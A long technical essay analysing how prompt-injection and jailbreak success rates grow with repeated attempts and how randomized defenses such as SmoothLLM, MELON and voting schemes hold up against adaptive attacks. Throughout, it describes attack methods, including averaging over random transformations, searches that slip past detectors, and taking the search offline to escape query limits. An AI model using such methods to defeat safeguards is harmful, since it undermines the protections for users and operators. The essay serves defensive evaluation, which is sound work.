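Some developers report how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated attempts, usually in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had the same 4.7% rate on each attempt, there would have been at least one success 38% of the time with ten attempts and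 99% of the time with 100.

Two different explanations fit this curve. One is that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of breaking 63% of the targets and no chance of breaking the other 37%. This would produce success rates of about 4.7%, 34% and 63% after one, ten and 100 attempts, almost exactly as measured, and further attempts would gain the attacker nothing. The other is that the unbroken share keeps shrinking with each tenfold increase in attempts by the same proportion as it did between ten and 100, in which case 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of the targets. Three measurements are too few to tell whether the remaining targets are safe or only slow to break.

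Attacks on later models succeed much less often on the first attempt. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports success rates of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The same card reports 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, which Gray Swan tested through its public interface, possibly with extra safeguards. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 0.1% and 1.0%. VentureBeat reports that when the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface as an agent, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

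| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if all targets were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | over 99.9% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, July test | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% (15) | 1.5% |

Every measured curve rises more slowly than the prediction, although rounding makes the comparison unreliable for Fable 5.1. Its reported rate of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the predicted rate after 15 attempts could be anything from 0.7% to 2.2%.

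The meaning of these curves depends on what counts as an attempt. In the July test, each attempt on Opus 5 used one of 1,130 ready-made injections, which covered 28 scenarios. Participants in a public competition had written them against various models, and the benchmark kept those that worked on many of the models. The curve therefore reflects differences between attacks as well as the model's randomness, and it doesn't show what someone could achieve by studying Opus 5 and writing new attacks.

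The September test used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the attack success rate for the same Opus 5 rose to 0.4% after one attempt and 4.8% after 15. The larger set probably explains much of the increase, but the setup had also changed, with Anthropic's classifiers now passing some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user's risk also depends heavily on the kind of task. For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

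Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the July figures and concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. In the formula, this means $p$ is falling but not reaching zero.

### A stronger attacker changes the curve

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that learns from earlier Claude models and then runs against new ones. Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In the July test, 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them.

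In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with this version of Shade and with a new one, trained for longer on more varied attacks. It ran each test with and without probes, which look for injected instructions in tool call results before the model acts on them.

| Attack program | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
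| Stronger Shade | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

The probes cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 4.5 in both tests. This protected 13 more scenarios against the earlier program but only two more against the stronger one, because a 12.80% success rate makes at least one success in 200 attempts very likely. The benefit of the same proportional reduction in $p$ therefore depends on how high $p$ was to begin with.

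Classifiers passed about 64% of the stronger program's requests to Opus 4.8, and all of the program's successful attacks came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack. A service that sends requests to more than one model, whether at random or by rule, gives a persistent attacker repeated chances to reach the weakest one.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. The program trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, and it could continue after its first hundred failures.

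### When failures have a cost

In practice, a provider may notice the failures and close the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the provider catches each failure with probability $d$ and bans the attacker. If the failure goes unnoticed, the attacker is back where he started and tries again. Let $S$ be the chance that he succeeds before a ban. Then

$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,S$$

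and solving for $S$ gives

$$S = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $d = 5\%$, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban. If the provider never catches failures, the chance is 100%.

| Success rate per attempt | No failures caught | 1% caught | 5% caught | 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% |

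The attacker continues until he succeeds or is detected, so his eventual chance of success depends mainly on how $p$ compares with $d$. Reducing $p$ no longer just delays him. If 5% of failures are caught, cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.1% lowers his eventual chance of success from 17% to 2%, even if he never gives up. Anthropic achieved a reduction of roughly this kind for Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser. Added safeguards cut the success rate of its own attack program, which had 100 attempts per environment, from 8.0% to 1.4%.

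Randomness can also help the defender after a first success. Against a fixed defense, a prompt that works once will work again. If a prompt works on only 1% of attempts, the attacker needs a new lucky attempt for each answer. If 5% of failures are caught and lead to a ban, an attacker who needs three separate answers has a 0.5% chance of getting all three before he is banned. This advantage disappears if the first answer contains everything he needs, or if it makes the model more willing to continue.

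A ban only works if the attacker can't easily come back. With a 17% chance of success per account, he needs about six accounts on average. The cost of an attack depends on the price of an account, which providers can raise by asking for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. A cap on attempts has the same weakness. With $p = 1\%$, a cap of 18 attempts limits the attacker about as much as catching 5% of his failures, but if the cap resets every day, it only spreads his attempts over more days.

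Bans also affect honest users. If one harmless message in 1,000 triggers a ban, a person who sends 1,000 messages a year has a 63% chance of losing their account that year. Providers can wait for several flagged messages or have a person review each case, but both give an attacker more attempts. Refusals alone are poor evidence of an attack, since people often rephrase a harmless question that a model has wrongly refused.

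None of this applies to a model whose weights are public. Someone who runs the model on their own computer has no account to lose, can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and can leave out the defense.

Providers can look for attacks by comparing messages across accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that classifiers that judge groups of similar queries resist leading iterative attacks much better, but that attacks adapted to these classifiers succeed up to 100% of the time.

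### Injections planted once

A person who types jailbreaks into a chat sees each response and can try again within seconds. Someone who hides an injection in a web page usually doesn't know which agents will read it, what their users have asked for or whether the attack worked. If one agent reads the page once, the attacker gets one attempt, so the single-attempt figures in the system cards apply.

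Many agents may read the same text. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, and any agent that summarizes its user's mail may follow the hidden instruction. Each inbox is one attempt, so if each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of following the instruction, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The attacker also gets a new attempt each day, with no further work, from an agent that checks the same page every morning.

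The next table compares these situations for an attack with a 1% success rate per attempt. It assumes that attempts are independent.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Chat with unlimited attempts and no detection | 100% |
| Chat with 18 attempts in total | 17% |
| Chat with 18 attempts a day, for 30 days | 99.6% |
| Chat with a ban that catches 5% of failures | 17% |
| The same ban, with ten accounts | 84% |
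| Injection that one agent reads once | 1% |
| Injection that 1,000 agents read once each | over 99.9% |

Randomness changes how the harm from a widespread injection is distributed. If 1,000 identical agents use the same fixed defense on the same text, the injection works on all of them or on none. If each agent makes its own random choices and the injection works 1% of the time, it will probably compromise about ten. The average number of compromised agents may be the same in both cases. A provider that most fears a mass compromise has reason to prefer the random defense, while one that can't accept a single breach has reason to prefer the fixed one. Real agents have different tasks and contexts, so even a fixed defense won't usually fail everywhere at once.

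Bans are less useful here because the provider may not know who planted the text. Detection can still help, since if one agent flags the page, the provider can block it for all the others. The number of agents that read the page before it is blocked determines the effective number of attempts.

### When a vote changes the outcome

Draw-once and voting defenses both give the attacker a fresh chance with each attempt, but voting can make each chance much smaller. The next table shows the effect of a majority vote over 11 independent draws. The last two columns assume that the provider catches 5% of failures.

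| Success rate per draw | Success rate per vote | Broken within 100 attempts, drawing once | Broken within 100 attempts, voting | Success before a ban, drawing once | Success before a ban, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 3% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | over 99.9% | 69% | 83% | 19% |
| 30% | 7.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% | 63% |
| 40% | 25% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% | 87% |
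| 60% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% | 98% |

Voting helps decisively against an attack that works on 10% of draws. Against one that works on 30%, it cuts the success rate per attempt by almost three quarters, but 100 attempts still break nearly every target. If attackers are limited to $N$ attempts, voting changes the outcome only if it brings the success rate per attempt well below $1/N$. With bans, it has to bring that rate well below $d$.

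Many jailbreaks in ordinary language succeed too reliably for this to work, as PAIR's remaining success against SmoothLLM suggests. An attacker who picks the most reliable prompt may also move from the top of the table to the bottom.

A vote can raise $d$ as well as lower $p$, if the provider treats a split vote as a sign of an attack. Suppose an attack works on 20% of draws, and watching for splits raises the share of failed attempts caught from 5% to 20%. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban then falls from 19% to about 6%. The provider would have to allow for honest users, whose borderline requests can also split the vote.

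The defender can make the retries that Lucas and colleagues describe useless without giving up the vote. If the system derives its random choices from the message and a secret key, the same message always produces the same altered copies and, if the model is deterministic, the same verdict. An attacker who edits the message still gets new copies and another chance, at the success rates in the table, so the vote must still keep the chance of success low for each edit.

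## Do randomized defenses hold against attackers who plan for them?

Resending an attack gives the attacker more draws at the same per-attempt success rate, $p$. An attacker who plans for a random defense tries to raise $p$ by finding one input that works under most of the defense's possible random choices. If such an input exists, voting stops helping. A majority vote over 11 draws lowers the success rate of an attack that works on 10% of draws to 0.03%, but raises the success rate of one that works on 90% of draws to 99.97%.

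### Random resizing and padding

Researchers first debated this question for image classifiers. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defended ImageNet classifiers by resizing each 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placing it at a random position in a 331-pixel square and filling the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifiers needed no retraining and lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

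The strongest attacker would look for one alteration that works under all 12,528 combinations, a search Xie and colleagues called "computationally impossible". They tested attackers who planned for fewer combinations. The table shows how one classifier, Inception-v3, performed against a strong attack that improves its alteration step by step.

| What the attacker planned for | Accuracy in the planned case | Accuracy with new random choices |
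|---|---|---|
| The classifier without the defense | 0% | 96.9% |
| One combination | 1.1% | 97.4% |
| 21 combinations | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The first two attackers had almost no effect. The third planned for 21 combinations, fewer than 0.2% of the total, and cut accuracy by about a third. A cruder one-step attack on the same 21 combinations lowered accuracy further, to 32.8%. Even so, a version of the defense combined with adversarial training came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 competition, where it faced 156 attacks.

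### Attacking the average

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defeated the defense without trying every combination. Their attacker knows the classifier and the range of random choices, but not which choice the system will make.

Most strong attacks on images follow the gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to move the classifier's output fastest in the direction the attacker wants. A random defense produces a different gradient on every draw, so a single one can be misleading. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to follow the average:

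$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f$ the classifier, and $t$ a random transformation from the distribution $T$. The attacker estimates the average from $m$ draws, changes the image slightly, and repeats with new draws.

The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. It depends on how much the draws differ, and hardly at all on how many transformations exist. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a single city. A defense with a trillion combinations is no harder to average over than one with 12,528 if the combinations vary by similar amounts. The attack on 21 combinations was weaker because it used the same 21 throughout and, as Athalye and colleagues put it, overfitted to them.

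The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and made it give whichever wrong label the attackers chose. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws. An image that fooled the classifier on 90% of draws would pass that test only 35% of the time, so most of these images must have worked on nearly all draws.

The same paper examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and broke six completely and one partly. One of the six included random transformations of the image, and its designers had called the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial", but the defense's accuracy also fell to 0%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which tested later image defenses, concludes that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it.

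However, averaging over the random choices helps an attacker only when one input can beat several of them. In the game with two filters, no attack beats both, so the attacker's average success rate stays at 50% regardless of planning. If every random choice required a different attack, as every password requires a different guess, protection would grow in proportion to the number of choices. But every combination of resizing choices gives the same network the same picture, and one alteration can fool it under nearly all of them.

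### Why tolerance removes the benefit

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most of these defenses were even weaker. They repeated five published attacks on random defenses but used a single draw at each step instead of an average over draws. The attack on random resizing still succeeded every time, with 200 gradient calculations instead of 30,000. The other four succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. An attack that takes many small steps, each with a new draw, averages over the draws anyway.

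Explicit averaging helped attackers only when the defense added much more randomness. Against randomized smoothing with heavy noise, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without it, using the same number of gradient calculations.

Heavy randomness also makes the model misclassify ordinary images, so developers retrain it on randomized images until it can handle them. Gao and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that the protection shrinks as the model gets better at handling the randomness. Each input in their setting is a single number, and the classifier predicts its class from its sign. Inputs are scattered around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1. The next table shows what their formulas give when that random number has a standard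 deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift an input by 0.5.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column is the usual measure of robustness. The random shift improves it only because the classifier gets more inputs wrong before anyone attacks it. The share it gets right under attack falls. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy, but the apparent robustness then disappears.

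The same thing happened with photographs. BaRT, a defense that applies several random transformations in a row, seemed to offer some protection before the team retrained the classifier. Retraining raised its ordinary accuracy above 90%, and attacks then succeeded nearly 100% of the time. (Randomized smoothing can still certify individual decisions, which is a separate use of the noise.)

Gao and colleagues conclude that designers need randomness that disrupts attacks without affecting ordinary inputs. SmoothLLM comes close to this for nonsense suffixes, but not for role-play jailbreaks, which tolerate its random character changes as well as ordinary questions do.

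### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

Robey and colleagues tried to attack SmoothLLM with knowledge of how it works. They had designed it to stop GCG, an attack that needs gradients. They proved that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because SmoothLLM changes characters at random and ends in a yes-or-no vote, so it provides no gradients.

That proof rules out one method of attack, but a similar obstacle did not protect the image defenses. Athalye and colleagues had replaced steps that lacked usable gradients with a smooth approximation. Robey and colleagues tried a similar attack on SmoothLLM. They built a differentiable approximation of the defense, ran GCG against the average over its random copies, and tested the resulting suffixes on the real defense with ten copies. These suffixes worked no better than ones built for an undefended model.

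This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The stand-in changes whole tokens, and only in the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM changes individual characters anywhere in the prompt. A suffix that still works after token changes could fail after character changes. GCG suffixes also transfer unreliably. In the same paper, suffixes built for Llama 2 didn't work on Vicuna, and those built for Vicuna didn't work on Llama 2. A suffix's failure to transfer from the stand-in therefore doesn't show that no robust suffix exists.

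The test also covered only suffix attacks. Someone planning for SmoothLLM could more easily write the jailbreak in ordinary language, which PAIR already does without gradients and with some success. Robey and colleagues list attacks with meaningful content for future work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim that adaptive attacks are no stronger, based on the same GCG experiment.

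### Later tests of smoothing

Papers that introduce new jailbreaks often test them against SmoothLLM. *PAPILLON* (2024) reports that its attack success rate dropped only slightly when SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt and swapped 20% of the characters. *CCJA* (2025) found that SmoothLLM stops GCG but does poorly against coherent prompts, including AutoDAN's.

In the independent audit by Pratap and colleagues, SmoothLLM and meaning-preserving rewrites left the average ASR slightly higher than no defense did. The audit also covered Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies of a prompt, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over the copies. Its average ASR was 10.7%, compared with 13.3% for no defense, but the effect varied by model. The ASR fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 and rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suspect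 that a model told to restore a fluent text will rebuild the jailbreak, since the visible 70% of a role-play prompt mostly determines the rest.

Their attackers didn't know which defense they faced, so this wasn't an adaptive test. The results still give a lower bound on how well an adaptive attacker could do, because an attacker who knows the defense can send the same prompts. They are also evidence that one input can work across most of the random choices. A prompt gets past SmoothLLM only if more than half of its altered copies succeed, and dozens of the prompts did so on Phi-4 and Granite, although nobody had optimized them against the defense.

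### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test of planned attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, targeting 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model proposes and revises attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

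None of the 12 defenses uses smoothing. Ten rely on special prompts, extra training or filters. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on secrets or repeated runs.

The DataSentinel paper reported that its detector, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret string, missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that got past the detector in every case and made the application do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Their published example redefines the application's task without including the secret string or interfering with the check. During training, their attacker received feedback from the detection model, which a real attacker might not have.

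The researchers tested MELON on 80 cases from AgentDojo. MELON runs an agent with and without the user's task and flags tool calls that match between the two runs. They compared the benchmark's standard attack with a search that made up to 800 attempts per case. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The last column is the median number of attempts before the first success, in the cases where the search succeeded.

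| Agent's model | Standard attack, no defense | Standard attack, MELON | Search, no defense | Search, MELON | Attempts needed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% | 100% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 71% | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 23% | 100% | 95% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 0% | 96% | 84% | 77 |

MELON blocks every standard attack on three of the four models, but it lowers the success rate of the search attack by 4 to 12 percentage points.

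Keeping MELON secret gave little protection. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The successful injections took effect only when the user's real task was present, so the two runs behaved differently and MELON had nothing to flag. Randomly varying the wording of the second run would probably not have helped much, because this kind of injection doesn't depend on the exact wording.

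MELON did somewhat better in the human competition, where only one task tested it and participants didn't know that a defense might be in place. Depending on the model, 0.0% to 2.4% of their submissions succeeded, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% without MELON. The success rate fell on five of the six models, but participants still produced 69 successful injections.

The search results don't separate the effect of planning from the effect of retrying, because a case counts as broken at the first success. They don't show how often the successful injection would work if the attacker sent it again, which is the more important number for a defense that makes new random choices each time.

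### How to test a random defense

Because of these failures, testers should first attack a defense with its random choices fixed, then repeat the attack with them restored. An attack that can't beat the fixed version is too weak to test the random one. If it beats only the fixed version, as in the test with one resizing combination, the attacker hasn't yet planned for the randomness. Gao and colleagues add that testers should tune simple attacks before building complicated ones, and compare attacks that use the same amount of computation.

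The tester should then optimize the attack against the defense's average behavior over random draws, using new draws at every step, and score the finished attack on draws that were not used to build it. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test needs enough draws to estimate the average accurately before anyone declares the attack a success, and notes that 10 to 30 had been typical. With 30 draws, an input that works half the time could easily work on 35% or 65% of them.

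A reported ASR also means little without the rule for counting successes. An input that works on half of all draws will count as a failure 99.9% of the time if it has to succeed on all ten of ten draws, but as a success 99.9% of the time if one is enough. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts, the number of draws behind each verdict, and the seeds, so that others can repeat the experiment. If a hosted model doesn't accept a seed, they can report the results of repeated runs instead.

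A defense should be tested against more than one kind of attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack on each input rather than the average result of each attack. Nasr and colleagues recommend including human attackers. In the 29 scenarios where they compared people with an automated search, the people collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring. One raised its score by repeating a string many times, which didn't demonstrate any real weakness in the defense.

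### The defenders' reply

Defenders can object that these attackers had unusual advantages. An outsider attacking a commercial service can't access the model's gradients and may get only a few queries before someone notices. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) summarizes earlier work on images as showing that random defenses hold up against attackers with limited access but fail against those with full access.

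Randomness hampers such an attacker by corrupting the feedback. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) expresses this for attackers who see only a classifier's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{observed}}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(\mathcal{D}(x))$$

The attacker wants to know the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of an input $x$, which measures how close $x$ is to working, but sees the loss of a randomly altered version, $\mathcal{D}(x)$. The randomness can make a better prompt look worse than a weaker one. If two versions of a prompt work on 20% and 30% of draws, the attacker would need to try each about 300 times to tell with reasonable confidence which is better. Gao and colleagues criticize random preprocessing but accept that it makes attacks harder for someone with few queries and limited knowledge of the transformations.

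They also point out that such an attacker might escape the limit by working out which transformations the defense uses, then doing the averaging on their own computer, where queries are unlimited and unmonitored. Only a range of transformations that keeps changing would prevent this. When the defense is published and the model is open, the attacker already knows which transformations are used.

The search by Nasr and colleagues shows that a lack of gradients does little by itself to stop an attacker. It relied on the agent's visible behavior and a second model's comments, and typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts to beat MELON. But MELON doesn't add noise to the feedback, so this result doesn't test the defenders' argument directly. Nasr and colleagues also reject the argument's premise, because they don't consider a defense secure if it fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware,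 even if few attackers would take the trouble.

A limit on queries hinders attackers most when they have one chance to plant an injection against a private system and can't practice on a copy. Jailbreaks in ordinary language are least affected, since an attacker can copy a working prompt from a public forum without any search.

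## What the guarantees assume and what they cover

A valid certificate holds for every attack in its set, but the guarantees for several chat model defenses hold only if the attack is fragile.

The masking certificate assumes that the attacker changes at most a set number of words in a message, for example three, but assumes nothing about how the classifier reacts to the new words. SmoothLLM's theorem sets no limit on the attacker's changes. It assumes that a jailbreak stops working once enough of its characters are altered, and gives the probability that a vote will then block it. Counting the words that differ between two messages shows whether an attack is within the certificate's limit, but checking whether an attack is fragile requires running altered copies of it through the model.

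In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim for a certificate of the first kind. Their system hides random tokens in the user's message, leaves the application's text intact, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests from fragments.

The paper's proof leads to the usual masking condition: more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + D$ of the copies must agree, where $D$ is the share of copies that contain an edited token. But the printed theorem and the algorithm that computes the certificates require only that more than $D$ agree. The paper reports certificates for a system that keeps 70% of the tokens, where $D$ is 0.7 for a single replacement. No certificate is possible at that setting, so the published figures are unreliable. A valid version must keep fewer than half of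 the tokens, which lowers accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, the model scored 67.9% with 70% of the tokens and 34.2% with 10%.

### SmoothLLM's theorem

Robey and colleagues call an adversarial suffix $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever $k$ or more of the suffix's characters change, and works otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy of the prompt does not produce a jailbreak. SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe, so with $N$ copies it blocks the attack if no more than half of them produce a jailbreak. The chance of this is

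$$\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

To find $\alpha$, suppose the prompt has $n$ characters, $b$ of them in the suffix, and the defense changes $c$ characters at random. The chance that at least $k$ of the changes fall in the suffix is

$$\alpha = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{b}{i}\binom{n-b}{c-i}\bigg/\binom{n}{c}$$

This leaves out a small correction for random characters that happen to match the ones they replace. It also fixes a mistake in the original paper, which in this notation has $\binom{c}{i}$ in place of $\binom{b}{i}$.

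If a defense changes 10% of the characters in a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, each copy has 24 changes, about ten of them in the suffix.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Copies that block it (α) | Ten-copy vote blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58% | 80% |
| 12 | 25% | 8% |
| 14 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 25 or more | 0% | never |

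The result depends heavily on $k$. If the defender expects eight changes to disable the attack but it can withstand eleven, the vote will almost never block it, instead of almost always. The defender of a live system can't look up $k$ for an incoming prompt, and doesn't even know whether the prompt contains a suffix.

### Attacks that fade instead of failing

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks have such a threshold. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests, changed more and more characters, and measured how often the attacks still worked on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with randomly swapped characters, the curve that fit best was

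$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This gives about 21% after one change, 4% after six and 2% after ten, and never less than 1.3%. When the defense replaced a single block of characters instead, the lower limit was 4.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher value.

A looser assumption therefore replaces the strict one. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if the jailbreak works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. This multiplies the strict version's $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$.

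Their worked case uses the 240-character prompt from the table. An organization accepts a remaining risk of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so $k = 6$. About 97.8% of copies have at least six changes in the suffix. Hence

$$\alpha \ge 0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.929$$

With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack at least 99.998% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for an organization that wants to block it 95% of the time, but by their formula two are enough. The attack would succeed only if both copies produced a jailbreak, and the chance of that is about 0.5%.

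However, the curve is an average over many suffixes, while the definition behind the theorem applies to each suffix separately. If 5% of suffixes survived any such change and the rest always failed, the average would be 5%, but the vote would block only 95% of attacks, no matter how many copies the system ran.

The average may also be too low. The curve, extended back to zero changes, gives a success rate of about 30%, which suggests that most of the suffixes didn't work on Llama 2 even unchanged. If the average includes those suffixes, the success rate after six changes among suffixes that did work would be nearer 14% than 4%.

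Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models and attacks, and they tested only models with seven billion parameters. They also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt the suffix to the defense.

### DR-Smoothing's theorem

Lin and colleagues, who designed DR-Smoothing, leave out the suffix altogether. Their theorem applies to any defense that alters a prompt $N$ times and takes a majority vote. The vote refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

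$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the chance that a single altered copy draws a refusal. The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value.

With ten copies and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound gives $\alpha \geq \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\ln(20)/20} \approx 0.887$. The exact requirement, calculated from the binomial sum, is lower.

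| Copies | α required by the theorem | α actually needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible (over 1) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Lin and colleagues' bound is loose for the small numbers of copies that a chat service can practically run, although they call it tight. The looseness makes the guarantee conservative, but it also means that the theorem guarantees nothing for their two-copy version, which did well in tests against GCG.

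To link $\alpha$ to $q$, the share of the prompt that the defense alters, they assume that $\alpha$ grows at least as fast as $Lq$ and call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant, though, is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, and this step needs a lower limit. They argue that repairing the damaged prompt raises $L$ but neither measure $L$ nor prove that it rises.

The theorem applies to coin flips in general. Whether it protects a model against jailbreaks depends entirely on $\alpha$, which varies between attacks.

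### When the attack isn't fragile

Defenders can measure $\alpha$ only on attacks they already have. If the model refuses only 40% of the altered copies of a new attack, the guarantee does not cover it, and voting makes the attack more likely to succeed. The chance of a refusal falls to 37% with ten copies and to less than 3% with 100.

Pratap and colleagues point out that these guarantees are conditional, and that SmoothLLM's does not tell operators that the defense can make jailbreaks more likely to succeed when the condition fails. This may explain why Phi-4 complied with more jailbreaks with SmoothLLM than without it. DR-Smoothing's guarantee does not cover every attack either. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR refine its prompts against the defended model, it succeeded on 22% of requests for Vicuna and 16% for GPT-3.5. A system that met the theorem's condition for $\varepsilon = 0.05$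 on every request would have kept these rates near 5% or lower.

The designers of these defenses can reply that they never meant the calculation to cover every attack. Robey and colleagues present their calculation as a way to choose settings under a "simplifying" assumption, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra want organizations to measure the decay on their own models before choosing $k$ and $N$.

Suppose the suffix in the 240-character example breaks after ten changes, so that a ten-copy vote blocks it 80% of the time. Doubling the number of copies raises this only to about 83%. Altering 15% of the characters instead of 10% raises it above 99.9%, with no extra model calls. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues also found that the attack success rate depended more on $q$ than on $N$. The formulas therefore help a defender choose settings against a known kind of attack, but they don't measure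 how safe the system is against a new kind.

### Errors by the judge

SmoothLLM's theorem counts a response as safe if the judge labels it safe. It therefore bounds how often the judge labels responses safe, which is the same as how often they are safe only if the judge is always right.

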